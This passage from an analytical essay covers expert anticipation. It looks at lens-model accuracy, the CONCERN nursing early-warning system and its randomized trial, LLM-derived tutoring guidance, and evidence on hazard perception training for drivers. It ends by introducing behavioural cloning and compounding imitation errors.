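- *Rₛ* is consistency, or how closely the nurse's ratings follow the nurse's own usual weights.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions fail to explain. It is positive if the nurse has noticed something real that isn't on the researcher's list, or combines the cues in a useful way that a weighted sum can't reproduce.

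If *C* is zero, accuracy is the product of the other three terms. A nurse with matching of 0.9 and consistency of 0.7, using cues with a validity of 0.8, would have an accuracy of about 0.5. With perfect matching and consistency, the nurse's accuracy would be 0.8, the validity of the cues.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected these measurements in *Determinants of linear judgment* from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Average achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80 and cue validity at 0.79. People matched the environment less well when there were more than three cues (0.71, against 0.88 with two or three), and someone watching a busy street has to use more than three.

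### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

A regression that predicts the nurse's ratings can also rate new patients in the nurse's place. It applies the same weights every time, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is *G* × *Rₑ*. The nurse's accuracy is that figure multiplied by a consistency below 1, plus whatever *C* contributes, so the model is more accurate unless *C* is large. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the models had an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people they were modelled on.

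The psychologists Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes drew attention to this result around 1970, Goldberg with clinicians' diagnoses and Dawes with university admissions. It is possible even though the model is derived entirely from the judge's ratings, because the regression keeps the policy behind the ratings and averages out lapses, which are mostly noise. For example, a tired nurse at 4 a.m. may give a 4 to a patient who would have got a 6 at noon.

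By the same equation, the judge should outperform the model only if *C* exceeds about 0.35, given average values for the other terms. The actual average of *C* was 0.05. However, the size of the model's advantage is less certain than these averages suggest. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier surveys of this research did not correct properly for measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

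### What a linear model leaves out

A model of a judge repeats the judge's systematic mistakes. If a nurse gives too much weight to the size of a baby's belly, the model will too, because removing the noise makes the judgments more consistent but doesn't bring the weights closer to how well each sign predicts the outcome.

A weighted sum of cues also describes some expert strategies poorly. Militello's neonatal nurses, for instance, looked for gut signs and signs of infection in combination. In a simple weighted sum, pale skin adds the same amount whether or not the belly has grown. A researcher can add a term for each pair of cues, but ten cues make 45 pairs, and there may not be enough recorded judgments to estimate that many weights.

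A more serious problem for anticipatory judgment is that someone has to list the cues first. *C* averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave people the cues and 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take the higher figure as a sign that people were using information the researchers had left out. A driver on a real street also has to find the cues, such as a door ajar, without being given a list.

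The weights can also mislead. If tall vans mostly park on narrow streets, researchers can't tell from a regression whether a driver slows for the vans or for the narrowness, and the weight may fall on the wrong cue. They would need paired controls to separate the two. Achievement is a correlation, so it doesn't measure how high or low the judgments are overall. A driver who always goes 10 mph slower than necessary gets the same score as one who always chooses the right speed, so even a perfect correlation doesn't show that someone takes precautions at the right threshold.

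### How CONCERN turns charting into a warning

Nurses who worry about a patient often act on that worry before they call a doctor, and in modern hospitals much of what they do is recorded with a time stamp. A team led by Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, built CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), a warning system that uses these records. Unlike the Mayo Clinic's Worry Factor, it doesn't require nurses to do any extra scoring.

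Rossetti (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who takes a patient's vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires them only every six. Another nurse withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse has dropped to around 60 from its usual 90 or so. A pulse of 60 is healthy for most people, so an alarm with a fixed threshold would not go off.

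*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the software that counted 15 kinds of entry, including temperature readings, comments attached to readings, withheld doses and medicines given as needed. It counted entries made at common and uncommon times separately for each kind, since a nurse who takes a pulse at an unusual hour probably has a reason. Another 21 features came from the text of nursing notes, such as mentions of an abnormal mental state or general concern. The model used how often nurses recorded vital signs and ignored the values.

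The designers needed nurses to tell them what the entries meant. Breathing rate, for instance, was the only vital sign that staff still measured by hand in patients who were not on a ventilator. Comments on oxygen readings often meant that a nurse kept turning up the oxygen to keep the reading normal while the patient was getting worse.

**A model estimates the risk.** The team developed the model on 217,166 past hospital stays to predict from one day's records whether a patient would deteriorate during the next day. Deterioration meant a cardiac arrest, an emergency team call, sepsis, a transfer to intensive care or death. The model uses the nurse's behaviour as the cue and takes its weights from what happened to patients, whereas a lens model of a judge would predict what the nurse does. As at the Mayo Clinic, worried nurses can bring about some of the events the model predicts.

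Every hour, the CONCERN system puts a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. It doesn't interrupt them with an alarm, but they can click on the icon to see which factors produced it. In their trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) planned to keep red to about 2% or 3% of patients so that staff would not learn to ignore it. They expected yellow to help most, because staff usually already know that a red patient is in trouble.

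The team also reports that CONCERN gives 42 hours more warning than standard scores. They base this figure on the finding that a red CONCERN score predicted an event 48 hours later about as well as a high score based on vital signs predicted one 6 hours later. It does not mean that CONCERN flags each patient 42 hours sooner.

### The trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested whether the icons helped patients. They randomly chose 37 of 74 units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and only staff on those 37 saw the score. The hospitals belonged to two health systems, each of which ran the trial for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025.

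The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. The numbers of deaths, sepsis cases and transfers below include only each patient's first such event.

| Outcome | CONCERN units (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Reported difference after adjustment |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
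| Average length of stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 11.2% shorter |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the risk of death ran from 22% to 47%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ clearly between the groups. The number reported for length of stay seems to contain an error, because both the averages in the table and the adjusted ratio of 0.914 imply a reduction of about 8.6%.

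NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% with usual care, which would mean one fewer death per 250 patients. This probably overstates the benefit slightly, because the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine. Applying the adjusted reduction to the usual-care death rate gives about one fewer death per 300 patients, which is still a large benefit for an intervention that displays a coloured icon.

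One would expect more transfers to intensive care if the warnings led staff to act earlier. But a patient who went to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, so extra transfers could lower the count of deaths without saving anyone. This probably explains only part of the difference, because the CONCERN units had about 58 more transfers and about 133 fewer deaths than expected from the raw usual-care rates.

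Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarises a follow-up analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer. Patients from CONCERN units were less likely to die in hospital. This is weaker support than it appears, because if the icons led staff to transfer patients who were less ill, those patients would have survived more often anyway.

The exclusions may also have biased the results. The researchers left out patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the trial's outcomes occurred. If a red icon prompted a conversation that led to such an order, the researchers would have excluded that patient from the CONCERN group and would not have counted the patient's death if one followed. They also abandoned a planned unit-level analysis because patients moved between units. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and all four hospitals belonged to urban health systems.

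Even so, few warning systems have randomised evidence this good. The trial can't show why the icons helped, because it compared them with usual care rather than with an icon based on vital signs or a daily list of the patients nurses were worried about. Some of the benefit may have come from prompting doctors to look again, whatever the prompt was based on.

*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what the nurses' behaviour adds. The study used intensive care records from 208 American hospitals to predict deaths and cardiac arrests 12 hours ahead. A standard score based on vital signs and a model that used only how often nurses recorded observations each had an area under the curve of 0.67. A model that used both kinds of information reached 0.71. Its alarms were correct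 26% of the time, against 12% for the standard score, so it gave about three false alarms for each correct one instead of about seven.

The dispute between experts and formulas called for this test, and the nurses' behaviour passed it. Their judgment may not account for all of the gain, though. Wan and colleagues fitted the combined model to the data but used the standard score unchanged, which gave the combined model an advantage. Doctors' orders and hospital rules also require more frequent checks on sicker patients, so a chart with many entries doesn't always reflect a nurse's own worry.

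### Relaying a judgment and acquiring it

Two patients might be equally pale and have the same normal vital signs. An experienced nurse notices that the first is pale and starts checking every hour, while a new nurse with too many patients doesn't notice that the second is. CONCERN could then show yellow for the first patient and green for the second. A system that had acquired the experienced nurse's judgment would rate them the same.

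CONCERN relays nurses' judgment. It has learned which kinds of nursing behaviour tend to come before harm, but not what the nurses saw. Rossetti and colleagues, who designed it, write in their 2021 paper that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk and the system makes that visible to everyone else. Rossetti also says, in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

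Relaying can be very valuable, because a doctor can't act on a nurse's worry without knowing about it. But a system that relays judgment can't replace the people whose judgment it relays. If a hospital cut its nursing staff because CONCERN was monitoring the patients, the remaining nurses would make fewer extra checks, so CONCERN would show green icons for more patients. That would seem to confirm that the cut was safe. The protocol mentions a milder version of this risk, that clinicians might overlook patients with a green icon.

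Automation could remove the signal even if nurses kept watching, because a monitor that records a patient's pulse every minute produces the same number of entries whether or not a nurse is worried. New equipment can also change what nurses record. *The Effect of Continuous Versus Periodic Vital Sign Monitoring on Disease Severity* reports that nurses entered more extra sets of vital signs after their hospital introduced continuous monitoring, though patients were no more or less ill than before when they reached intensive care. A model trained on records from before the change could have misclassified the extra entries as signs of worry.

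Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to add more comments and highlights as monitors take over the measurements, and they plan to adapt the model. That is reasonable for monitors, but not for software that also writes the comments, because a note drafted from monitor data would be the same whether or not the nurse was alarmed. Software that transcribed what the nurse said at the bedside might preserve evidence of the nurse's concern, if nurses voiced their doubts.

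Nurses may also change how they chart once they know how the score works. Partly for this reason, the team planned to update the model every three months, but decided after an interim analysis that it didn't need to. In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, suggests that it might be a good thing if nurses charted more to show their worry. That seems right as long as they do it only when they are worried. She also points out that charting habits vary from nurse to nurse, that busy nurses enter their readings late, and that an anxious relative may prompt an extra check, so the worry that CONCERN relays is not always the nurse's.

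To acquire a nurse's judgment, a system would have to learn from what the nurse perceived. Developers could try to train a model to predict a nurse's extra checks from the patient's condition, much as a driving model learns to copy a driver's actions from what the driver saw. But charts seldom record cues such as a patient's face looking different from yesterday, and a model trained only on charts can't learn to use cues they leave out.

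### Guidance drawn from tutors' replies

Tutoring transcripts are better in this respect, because they include the pupil's mistake and the conversation that led to it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses 700 exchanges in which a primary school pupil gets a maths question wrong. Each one comes with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

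Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored maths. Each read one set of guidance, or none, then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the replies from the 456 participants in the analysis fell short of the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

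| Guidance the novices received | Average gap from experts (points) |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any exchanges | 0.48 |
| From the exchanges, but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| From the interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| From the exchanges, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

Novices who got the eight steps scored about half a point closer to the experts than those who got the interview guidance, and their average score was practically the same as the experts'. The gain was mainly in tone. They scored 0.82 points higher than the interview group for caring, while the difference in usefulness could easily have been due to chance. About 60% of their replies opened with something like "Good try".

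This makes it doubtful that GPT-4o had uncovered knowledge the experts couldn't express. The first of the eight steps was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, whereas the interview guidance listed encouragement as one option in a long menu. Novices may have found a definite first step easier to follow. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and they scored about as well overall with general tips from a college's tutoring website as with the guidance from the exchanges. Replies written with the tips scored better for caring, but those written with the guidance scored 0.4 points better for usefulness, so the model had probably learned something about teaching maths from the experts' replies.

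Another weakness is that the same language model wrote the guidance and scored the novices' work. The results were similar when Grok, a model from another company, did the scoring. Eight experienced tutors also scored a sample of 40 replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's for caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well for usefulness (0.54). GPT-4o's own replies, written with the eight-step guidance, scored higher than the experts' replies. Because no pupils read the new replies, the experiment can't show whether the model had become a better tutor than the experts or the scores measured something other than expertise.

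The eight steps have one important advantage over CONCERN, which is that novices could go on using what was learned from the experts' behaviour even if every expert tutor retired. But in this kind of tutoring the mistake is already on the screen and the tutor only has to respond to it, so there are no latent hazards. In a recording of an expert driver who slows for a van, by contrast, nothing happens afterwards, and dozens of other objects are in view. A language model asked to explain the driver's behaviour might well write "slow down near parked vehicles", but it could have got that from the Highway Code. GPT-4o wrote tutoring guidance about as good as the guidance from the interviews without being given a single exchange, so anyone who tries this method on drivers should also ask the model for its advice before showing it the recordings.

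## Training people to anticipate hazards

Learner drivers may have read that parked vans can hide children, but in moving traffic they still have to spot the van that matters in time to slow down. Courses in anticipation therefore consist mostly of practice on examples, and they show learners what an expert would have noticed.

The source of a course's content also matters. In a 2013 meta-analysis of studies from several fields, learners whose teaching was based on cognitive task analysis outperformed learners whose course content came from other sources by an average of 0.871 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the first group did better than about 81% of the second. But the meta-analysis included few studies, and the effect varied a lot with the version of cognitive task analysis and the type of training, so the average is a poor predictor of what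 any one course will achieve.

### How the courses work

Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), a computer course from the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, lets learners make mistakes before it explains them. *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) describes a version with nine scenes. Each scene is a series of photographs taken from the driver's seat as the car approaches a possible hazard, and learners click wherever they would look if they were driving. In one scene, cars in the left lane hide part of a pedestrian crossing, and the correct place to click is the area in front of the leading car.

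The learner first goes through the scenes as a test, without feedback, then sees a diagram of each scene from above and tries the photographs again. If the learner clicks the correct area, the course displays a congratulatory message and draws a red oval around the area. After a miss, the course repeats the sequence, and after a second miss, it marks the area and explains the danger. Finally, the learner repeats the original test. Missing a hazard in the course is useful because learners would rarely learn anything from the same mistake on a real road.

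*Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026) describes a Dutch simulator course with about four hours of lessons in two parts. In the first, a camera tracks the learner's head and the software points out places the learner failed to check. In the second, the learner drives through scenes with hidden hazards, and missing one can lead to a virtual crash. The aim is for the learner to discover how to avoid the same crash next time.

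#### Expert commentary

In expert commentary training, an experienced driver talks over film of a journey, saying for instance that a van is blocking the view on the left and that it is time to slow down. The learner hears what the expert noticed and when. In some courses, learners then give their own commentary, and an instructor points out what they missed.

The psychologist Frank McKenna and colleagues found in 2006 that this kind of training led drivers to choose lower speeds in video tests. In a 2010 simulator experiment by Crundall and colleagues, learners with commentary training slowed down earlier for hazards and had fewer crashes than untrained learners. These results are encouraging because they concern taking precautions as well as noticing hazards. However, Crundall and two colleagues later found that people responded to hazards more slowly while giving a commentary, so commentary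 is probably better as a training exercise than as a driving habit. An expert's commentary also leaves out whatever the expert can't put into words, as the surgeons' lessons did.

#### Comparing choices with an expert panel

ShadowBox, which Gary Klein developed from an idea by the firefighter Neil Hintze, suits slower decisions. The learner reads about or watches an incident that stops at several decision points. At each one, the learner ranks a few actions to take, cues to monitor or pieces of information to seek, and writes down the reasons. The learner then sees how a small panel of experts had already ranked the same options and why, and notes what the experts considered that the learner did not.

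In a case about the hospital patient who had gone quiet, a student nurse might favour waiting for the next scheduled check because the vital signs were normal. The panel might have ranked that option last because the patient had changed since the morning. The student needs to see that reason, as well as the correct ranking, to be able to apply it to a patient with different symptoms.

Klein and Joseph Borders reported in 2016 that soldiers and marines who had this training matched the experts' rankings of options more closely than a comparison group did. But matching a panel's rankings shows good judgment only if the panel has good judgment, which is another reason to use recorded cases when choosing experts.

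#### Courses for pilots

WeatherWise, Wiggins and O'Hare's weather course, first teaches pilots the visual cues described earlier. The pilots then practise on pictures of worsening weather, deciding when conditions have changed enough to reconsider the flight. In Wiggins and O'Hare's 2003 evaluation, pilots who had taken the course made more timely weather decisions on a simulated flight than pilots who had not.

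Airline crews learn a broader routine called threat and error management, which Robert Helmreich and colleagues at the University of Texas developed in the 1990s. A threat is anything outside the crew's control that makes a flight harder to manage, such as fog at the destination or a late change of runway. Before departure and again before landing, the crew name the threats they expect and agree what to do about each. If they expect fog, they might choose another airfield and a time by which they will turn towards it. Crews also practise catching their own errors before these lead to a dangerous situation, such as approaching the runway too fast.

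This routine gives pilots a fixed moment to think about hazards, and it makes turning back easier because they have already agreed on it. It doesn't teach them to recognise a subtle change in the cloud, and a bored crew could still recite the same three threats before every flight. Most of the evidence comes from audits before and after training. At Continental Airlines, cockpit observers recorded fewer checklist errors and fewer badly controlled approaches after the airline trained its crews, but the audits had no untrained comparison group.

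### Gains on tests

The evidence for driving courses is much stronger, at least for test scores. *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) combined 57 papers on training road users. On average, training improved drivers' hazard perception by 0.78 standard deviations, cyclists' by 0.97, pedestrians' by 0.64 and motorcyclists' by 0.42. Only the figure for drivers comes from many studies (42), and the results varied considerably with the skill measured and the type of training.

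Courses that made learners respond produced more consistent gains than courses that only had them watch or read. Single sessions also produced more consistent gains than courses with several sessions. This is surprising if anticipation takes years of experience to develop. Perhaps a short course can teach learners where to look, which improves their scores on many tests, without teaching them the rest of what an experienced driver knows.

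The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State. One group took hazard training on intersections, curves and rear-end collisions, using scenes from RAPT. The other watched videos about vehicle maintenance. The table gives each group's average score on a hazard perception test.

| When they took the test | Learners who took it | Trained group | Control group |
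|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 1,437 | 39% | 38% |
| Soon after training | 1,360 | 63% | 40% |
| About 65 days later | 210 | 58% | 43% |

The trained group kept most of its improvement, but its lead over the control group shrank from 24 points to 15. The last row is less certain than the others because few learners had taken the third test when the researchers analysed the data. The National Academies point out that the questions were the same each time, so some learners may have got better at the test itself. The test also had no time limit, so, like the films with a frozen last frame, it may not measure how well learners pick up a cue while the scene is moving.

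About two-thirds of the Washington learners installed a phone app that recorded their driving. The National Academies estimated that phone distractions rose by about 16 per 100 miles in the control group and hardly changed in the trained group, which led to the report's headline finding of 17 fewer distractions per 100 miles. But the trained group had started with 12 more distractions per 100 miles than the control group. It had also started with less speeding, and its speeding then fell by less than the control group's. In both cases the initial difference disappeared, as one would expect if it were partly due to chance. The training did not noticeably change hard braking. The National Academies also cite a 2022 study by Mark Horswill and colleagues, who reported that an online course reduced both heavy braking and speeding in everyday driving, so the evidence on behaviour is mixed.

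Eye tracking provides better evidence that training changes what drivers do outside a test. Thomas and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which novices trained with RAPT looked at the critical part of a simulated scene 77.4% of the time, against 40.0% for untrained novices. On real roads the figures were 64.4% and 37.3%. Trained drivers did better even in scenes unlike those in the course, and the benefit was still there a week later. Another field evaluation found that drivers kept such skills for up to a year. *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training and driving test?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, describes the improvement in observation as permanent. This seems too strong, since Prabhakharan and colleagues treat long-term retention as an open question.

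### Effects on accidents

NHTSA, the American road safety agency, cites a 2015 review of 19 studies of hazard perception training for drivers under 21. Learners improved in all 19, but none of the studies measured crashes. Larger studies in California, Britain and the Netherlands have followed drivers through their first year on the road. *Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024) summarises the British study, a government-funded trial. That trial also tested other interventions, but the table covers only hazard training.

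| Study | Training | Share who took it | Drivers (trained or offered training / comparison) | Accidents in the first year (same order) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, California | RAPT, about 17 minutes with tests | 95% | 2,663 / 2,588 | 0.082 / 0.089 per driver |
| Helman and Weekley, Britain | Three online modules | 11% completed at least one | 803 / 948 | 0.041 / 0.045 per 1,000 miles |
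| Kuipers and colleagues, Netherlands | About four hours on a simulator | All | 124 / 462 | 10% / 9% of drivers had one |

None of these differences is statistically significant.

#### California

The Californian researchers recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 at six licensing offices, right after they passed their driving test. Each office alternated by week between giving all its recruits RAPT and giving them only RAPT's opening test, and the two groups were very similar. Trained drivers improved from 2.0 to 6.8 correct scenes out of nine. State records then showed 213 crashes in the trained group and 226 in the comparison group. These counts are consistent with training having any effect from about a quarter fewer crashes per driver to a tenth more.

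The result that attracted attention came from analyzing young men and women separately. Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 42% fewer in the researchers' model. Trained women had 10.7% more crashes than untrained women, but this could easily be chance, since the interval ran from about 16% fewer to 46% more. The difference between the sexes was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

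Thomas and colleagues suggest either that young men had more crashes to prevent, partly because they drive and speed more, or that they learned better from a computer. SWOV also favours the first explanation. A lower starting risk could explain why women benefited less, but it wouldn't explain an increase in their crashes, if the increase is real. Among the men, crashes were lower in the trained group at 17 and 18 but slightly higher at 16 (0.096 per driver, against 0.080).

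The researchers had planned to compare the sexes, so they did not find the difference by searching the results for a group that the course helped. But they had not expected a difference, and earlier studies had not found one, so the overall result is probably a better guide to the course's effect than the result for either sex alone. The Delaware Department of Education (2026) has described plans for a replication in high school driving courses, partly to find out why the reduction appeared only in young men.

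#### Britain

The Driver2020 trial offered learner drivers hazard training, a practice logbook or a classroom course, and offered newly qualified drivers a mentoring agreement or an app that gave feedback on their driving. None of the five interventions reduced the number of collisions drivers reported in their first year. But only 3% to 16% of the people offered each one took part, even though completing a single module counted as taking part in the hazard training. Many driving tests were also cancelled because of the pandemic, which left the trial with fewer than half the learners it had planned for.

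Too few learners used the hazard training for a separate comparison of their collisions. They reported less speeding than the control group in their first three months, scoring 11.4 against 14.3 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They also needed slightly fewer attempts at the theory test, which includes the hazard perception test. But young people who volunteered for extra safety training may have been more careful to begin with. And because every learner in Britain has to pass a hazard perception test, the trial compared extra training with ordinary preparation for that test rather than with no training.

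#### The Netherlands

Kuipers and colleagues used 15 years of data from 2,372 people who had learned to drive partly on simulators. Some simulators offered a hazard course and others did not, so learners did not choose their group. Those who took the course needed about four fewer hours of lessons on the road, and 64% passed their driving exam at the first attempt, compared with 52% of the others. After licensing, the two groups reported similar numbers of violations, errors and accidents.

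The cohort is large, but only 124 trained drivers provided first-year accident data, and about 12 of them had an accident, so the study can't rule out a one-third reduction in accidents. It also doesn't clearly show that the trained group was better at seeing hazards, because the control group's simulators couldn't track where learners looked and the two groups had similar safety scores on the simulator test. The result is more disappointing because an earlier comparison of Dutch simulator students had found 31% fewer accidents among those who received automatic feedback on where they looked. The lead author works for the company that makes the simulators, so finding no benefit after licensing runs against his employer's interest.

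### The hazard perception test as a licensing tool

A licensing test avoids the problem of low uptake because nobody can get a licence without preparing for it. This was part of the original case for the British test. Early research at the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) found that training could bring learners' scores close to those of experienced drivers. If those scores also reflected accident risk, making learners train should reduce accidents. In interviews for Driver2020, learners said they were attracted to material that would help them pass.

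Britain introduced its hazard perception test in 2002. TRL later said the training that came with it had substantially reduced new drivers' risk of some types of collision. A 2008 study by Pat Wells and colleagues put the reduction at about 11% for accidents that did not happen at low speed and for which the driver accepted some blame. Anticipation is more likely to prevent these accidents than ones such as being hit from behind at a red light. But comparing drivers before and after a national change can't fully separate the test's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

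There is also some evidence that scores predict crashes. NHTSA cites a 2015 study by Horswill and colleagues, in which new drivers who failed a hazard perception test were more likely to crash in the following year. In Washington, learners who scored 10 percentage points higher on the questions about rear-end collisions had nearly 20% lower odds of being in the riskiest group of drivers. This is weaker evidence because the researchers defined risk by behaviour such as speeding and phone use, not by crashes. Scores on intersections and curves did not predict who would be in the riskiest group.

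In California, by contrast, neither scores before training, scores after it nor the improvement between them predicted crashes. Thomas and colleagues note that experienced drivers often do no better than novices on tests like this, in which people click on photographs, even when eye tracking shows that the experienced drivers recognise hazards better on the road. The second Californian test also reused the first test's photographs, so a learner could do well by remembering where to click.

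A test that predicts crashes well may become less useful once people train for it. Learners who haven't practised the test might score well because of long practice at driving, good concentration or a cautious temperament, all of which also help on the road. Practising the test may produce the same score without any of these, which would make the score a less reliable guide to risk, though the practice could still have done some good. Using new scenes in every test would make it harder to raise a score by memory alone.

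The National Academies propose an initial pass mark of 63% because that was the trained group's average, but about half of the trained learners scored below it. The researchers point out that learners would probably try harder if their licences depended on the result. Before any state adopts that mark, it would be sensible to check that people who fail crash more often than people who pass.

### Why higher scores have not clearly reduced accidents

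Low uptake explains much of the British result. With 11% of the group using the hazard training, preventing 20% of its users' collisions would have cut the whole group's collisions by only about 2%. Even preventing all of its users' collisions would have cut the total by 11%, which is probably too small to detect in a comparison of 803 drivers with 948. But low uptake can't explain the results from California or the Netherlands, where nearly everyone in the trained group took the course.

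All three studies had too few accidents to detect a modest benefit. At the Californian crash rate, a trial would need roughly 17,000 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. The Californian trial, the largest of the three, had about 2,600 in each. A 10% reduction would be well worth such a short course, because training 112 drivers would take about 33 hours in total and prevent about one crash in the first year.

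New trials may not settle whether training reduces crashes. The registration for the *Washington State Driving Intervention Research Study*, copied by Veeva and BiotechHunter, describes a plan to enrol 8,000 learners, compare four types of training and use state crash records. The trial is due to finish in February 2027. If the groups are equal in size and crash as often as the Californian drivers did, it could reliably detect a reduction in crashes of about a quarter, but not a tenth. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training for reducing crash risk in novice adolescent drivers* describes a plan for a Pennsylvania trial to assign 333 learners to each of three groups and follow them for six months after licensing. At the Californian rate, each group would have about 15 crashes.

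The third possible explanation is poor far transfer. An AI system could have the same problem, doing well on test scenes but badly on the road. RAPT's eye-tracking results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because trained drivers looked in the right places on real roads and in unfamiliar scenes. But those drivers wore eye trackers and had a researcher in the car. A teenager driving at night with friends has many more distractions and nobody checking where they look. Hazards are also much rarer on the road than in a course, so drivers may gradually stop looking for them. The Dutch learners practised their hidden-hazard scenes only once, early in their training, and Kuipers and colleagues suggest repeating the practice throughout the learning period.

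Finally, a driver may see the hazard and choose not to slow down. Kuipers and colleagues distinguish hazard awareness, the skill of detecting and anticipating particular hazards, from risk awareness, a general tendency to keep a safety margin. They think hazard awareness is easier to improve through training, because safety margins depend heavily on emotion and motivation. In their data, drivers reported fewer errors but more violations in their most recent year of driving than in their first. Drivers who thought they were more skilled than others also reported more violations in the most recent year. If a course makes learners more confident, they may use some of their new skill to drive faster instead of more safely.

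A driver who is looking straight at the gap beside a van may still be going too fast to stop. RAPT teaches and tests where to look, but not how fast to drive. Courses that also teach drivers when to slow down, as expert commentary can, may therefore be more likely to prevent accidents, though no large trial has shown this.

These explanations could all be true, but some have more evidence than others. The shortage of accidents is enough to explain why no study found a clear overall benefit, so it is too early to conclude that the skill doesn't transfer or that drivers ignore what they see. Researchers could learn more by recording how fast trained and untrained drivers pass parked vans on ordinary streets, with and without a camera recording where they look. Each journey would provide several observations, whereas most new drivers go a year without a crash.

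## Training AI systems on expert demonstrations

An AI system could also be trained on recordings of how fast experienced drivers pass parked vans and what they could see at the time. Drivers slow down more for some vans even when they can't explain why those vans worry them more, so these demonstrations might pass on tacit knowledge that interviews miss.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to choose the action that the expert chose in the same situation. Suppose a recording contains *N* moments, and at moment *i* the driver saw *xᵢ* and did *aᵢ*. Training searches for the policy *π* with the lowest average loss:

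*L*(*π*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *ℓ*(*π*(*xᵢ*), *aᵢ*)

The loss *ℓ* measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the basic version, in which *ℓ* is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they are the same, so *L* is the share of moments at which the policy disagrees with the expert. For a continuous choice such as speed, developers can use the squared difference. If the expert passed the van at 20 mph, a policy that chose 21 would have a loss of 1 at that moment, and one that chose 28 would have a loss of 64. The formula has no term for children or crashes, so the policy learns to slow for the van only because the expert did.

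The trouble is that a policy's actions affect what it sees next. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it gets a view of the road that the expert never recorded, so its next action is likely to be worse. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the policy has a probability *ε* of making a mistake at each step while it is still on the expert's path. In the worst case, the first mistake leads somewhere so unfamiliar that the policy gets every later step wrong too. A mistake at the first step then costs *T* steps, a mistake at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps is about

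*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ *εT*²/2.

An *ε* of 0.001 over 100 steps gives about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if one mistake never led to another. Over 200 steps, the number is nearly 19. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows more generally that if each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's total penalty over *T* steps exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²*ε*. In some tasks, the excess does grow with the square of the length.

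They demonstrated the problem with a racing game in which the track floats in space and the computer has to steer from an image five times a second. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls. The expert's laps were nearly all alike, so they contained hardly any examples of getting back from the edge. A second game, Super Mario Bros., is more relevant to anticipation, because it shows that an expert who anticipates well rarely gets into trouble and so rarely demonstrates how to recover. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy trained on its play often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no example of what to do next.

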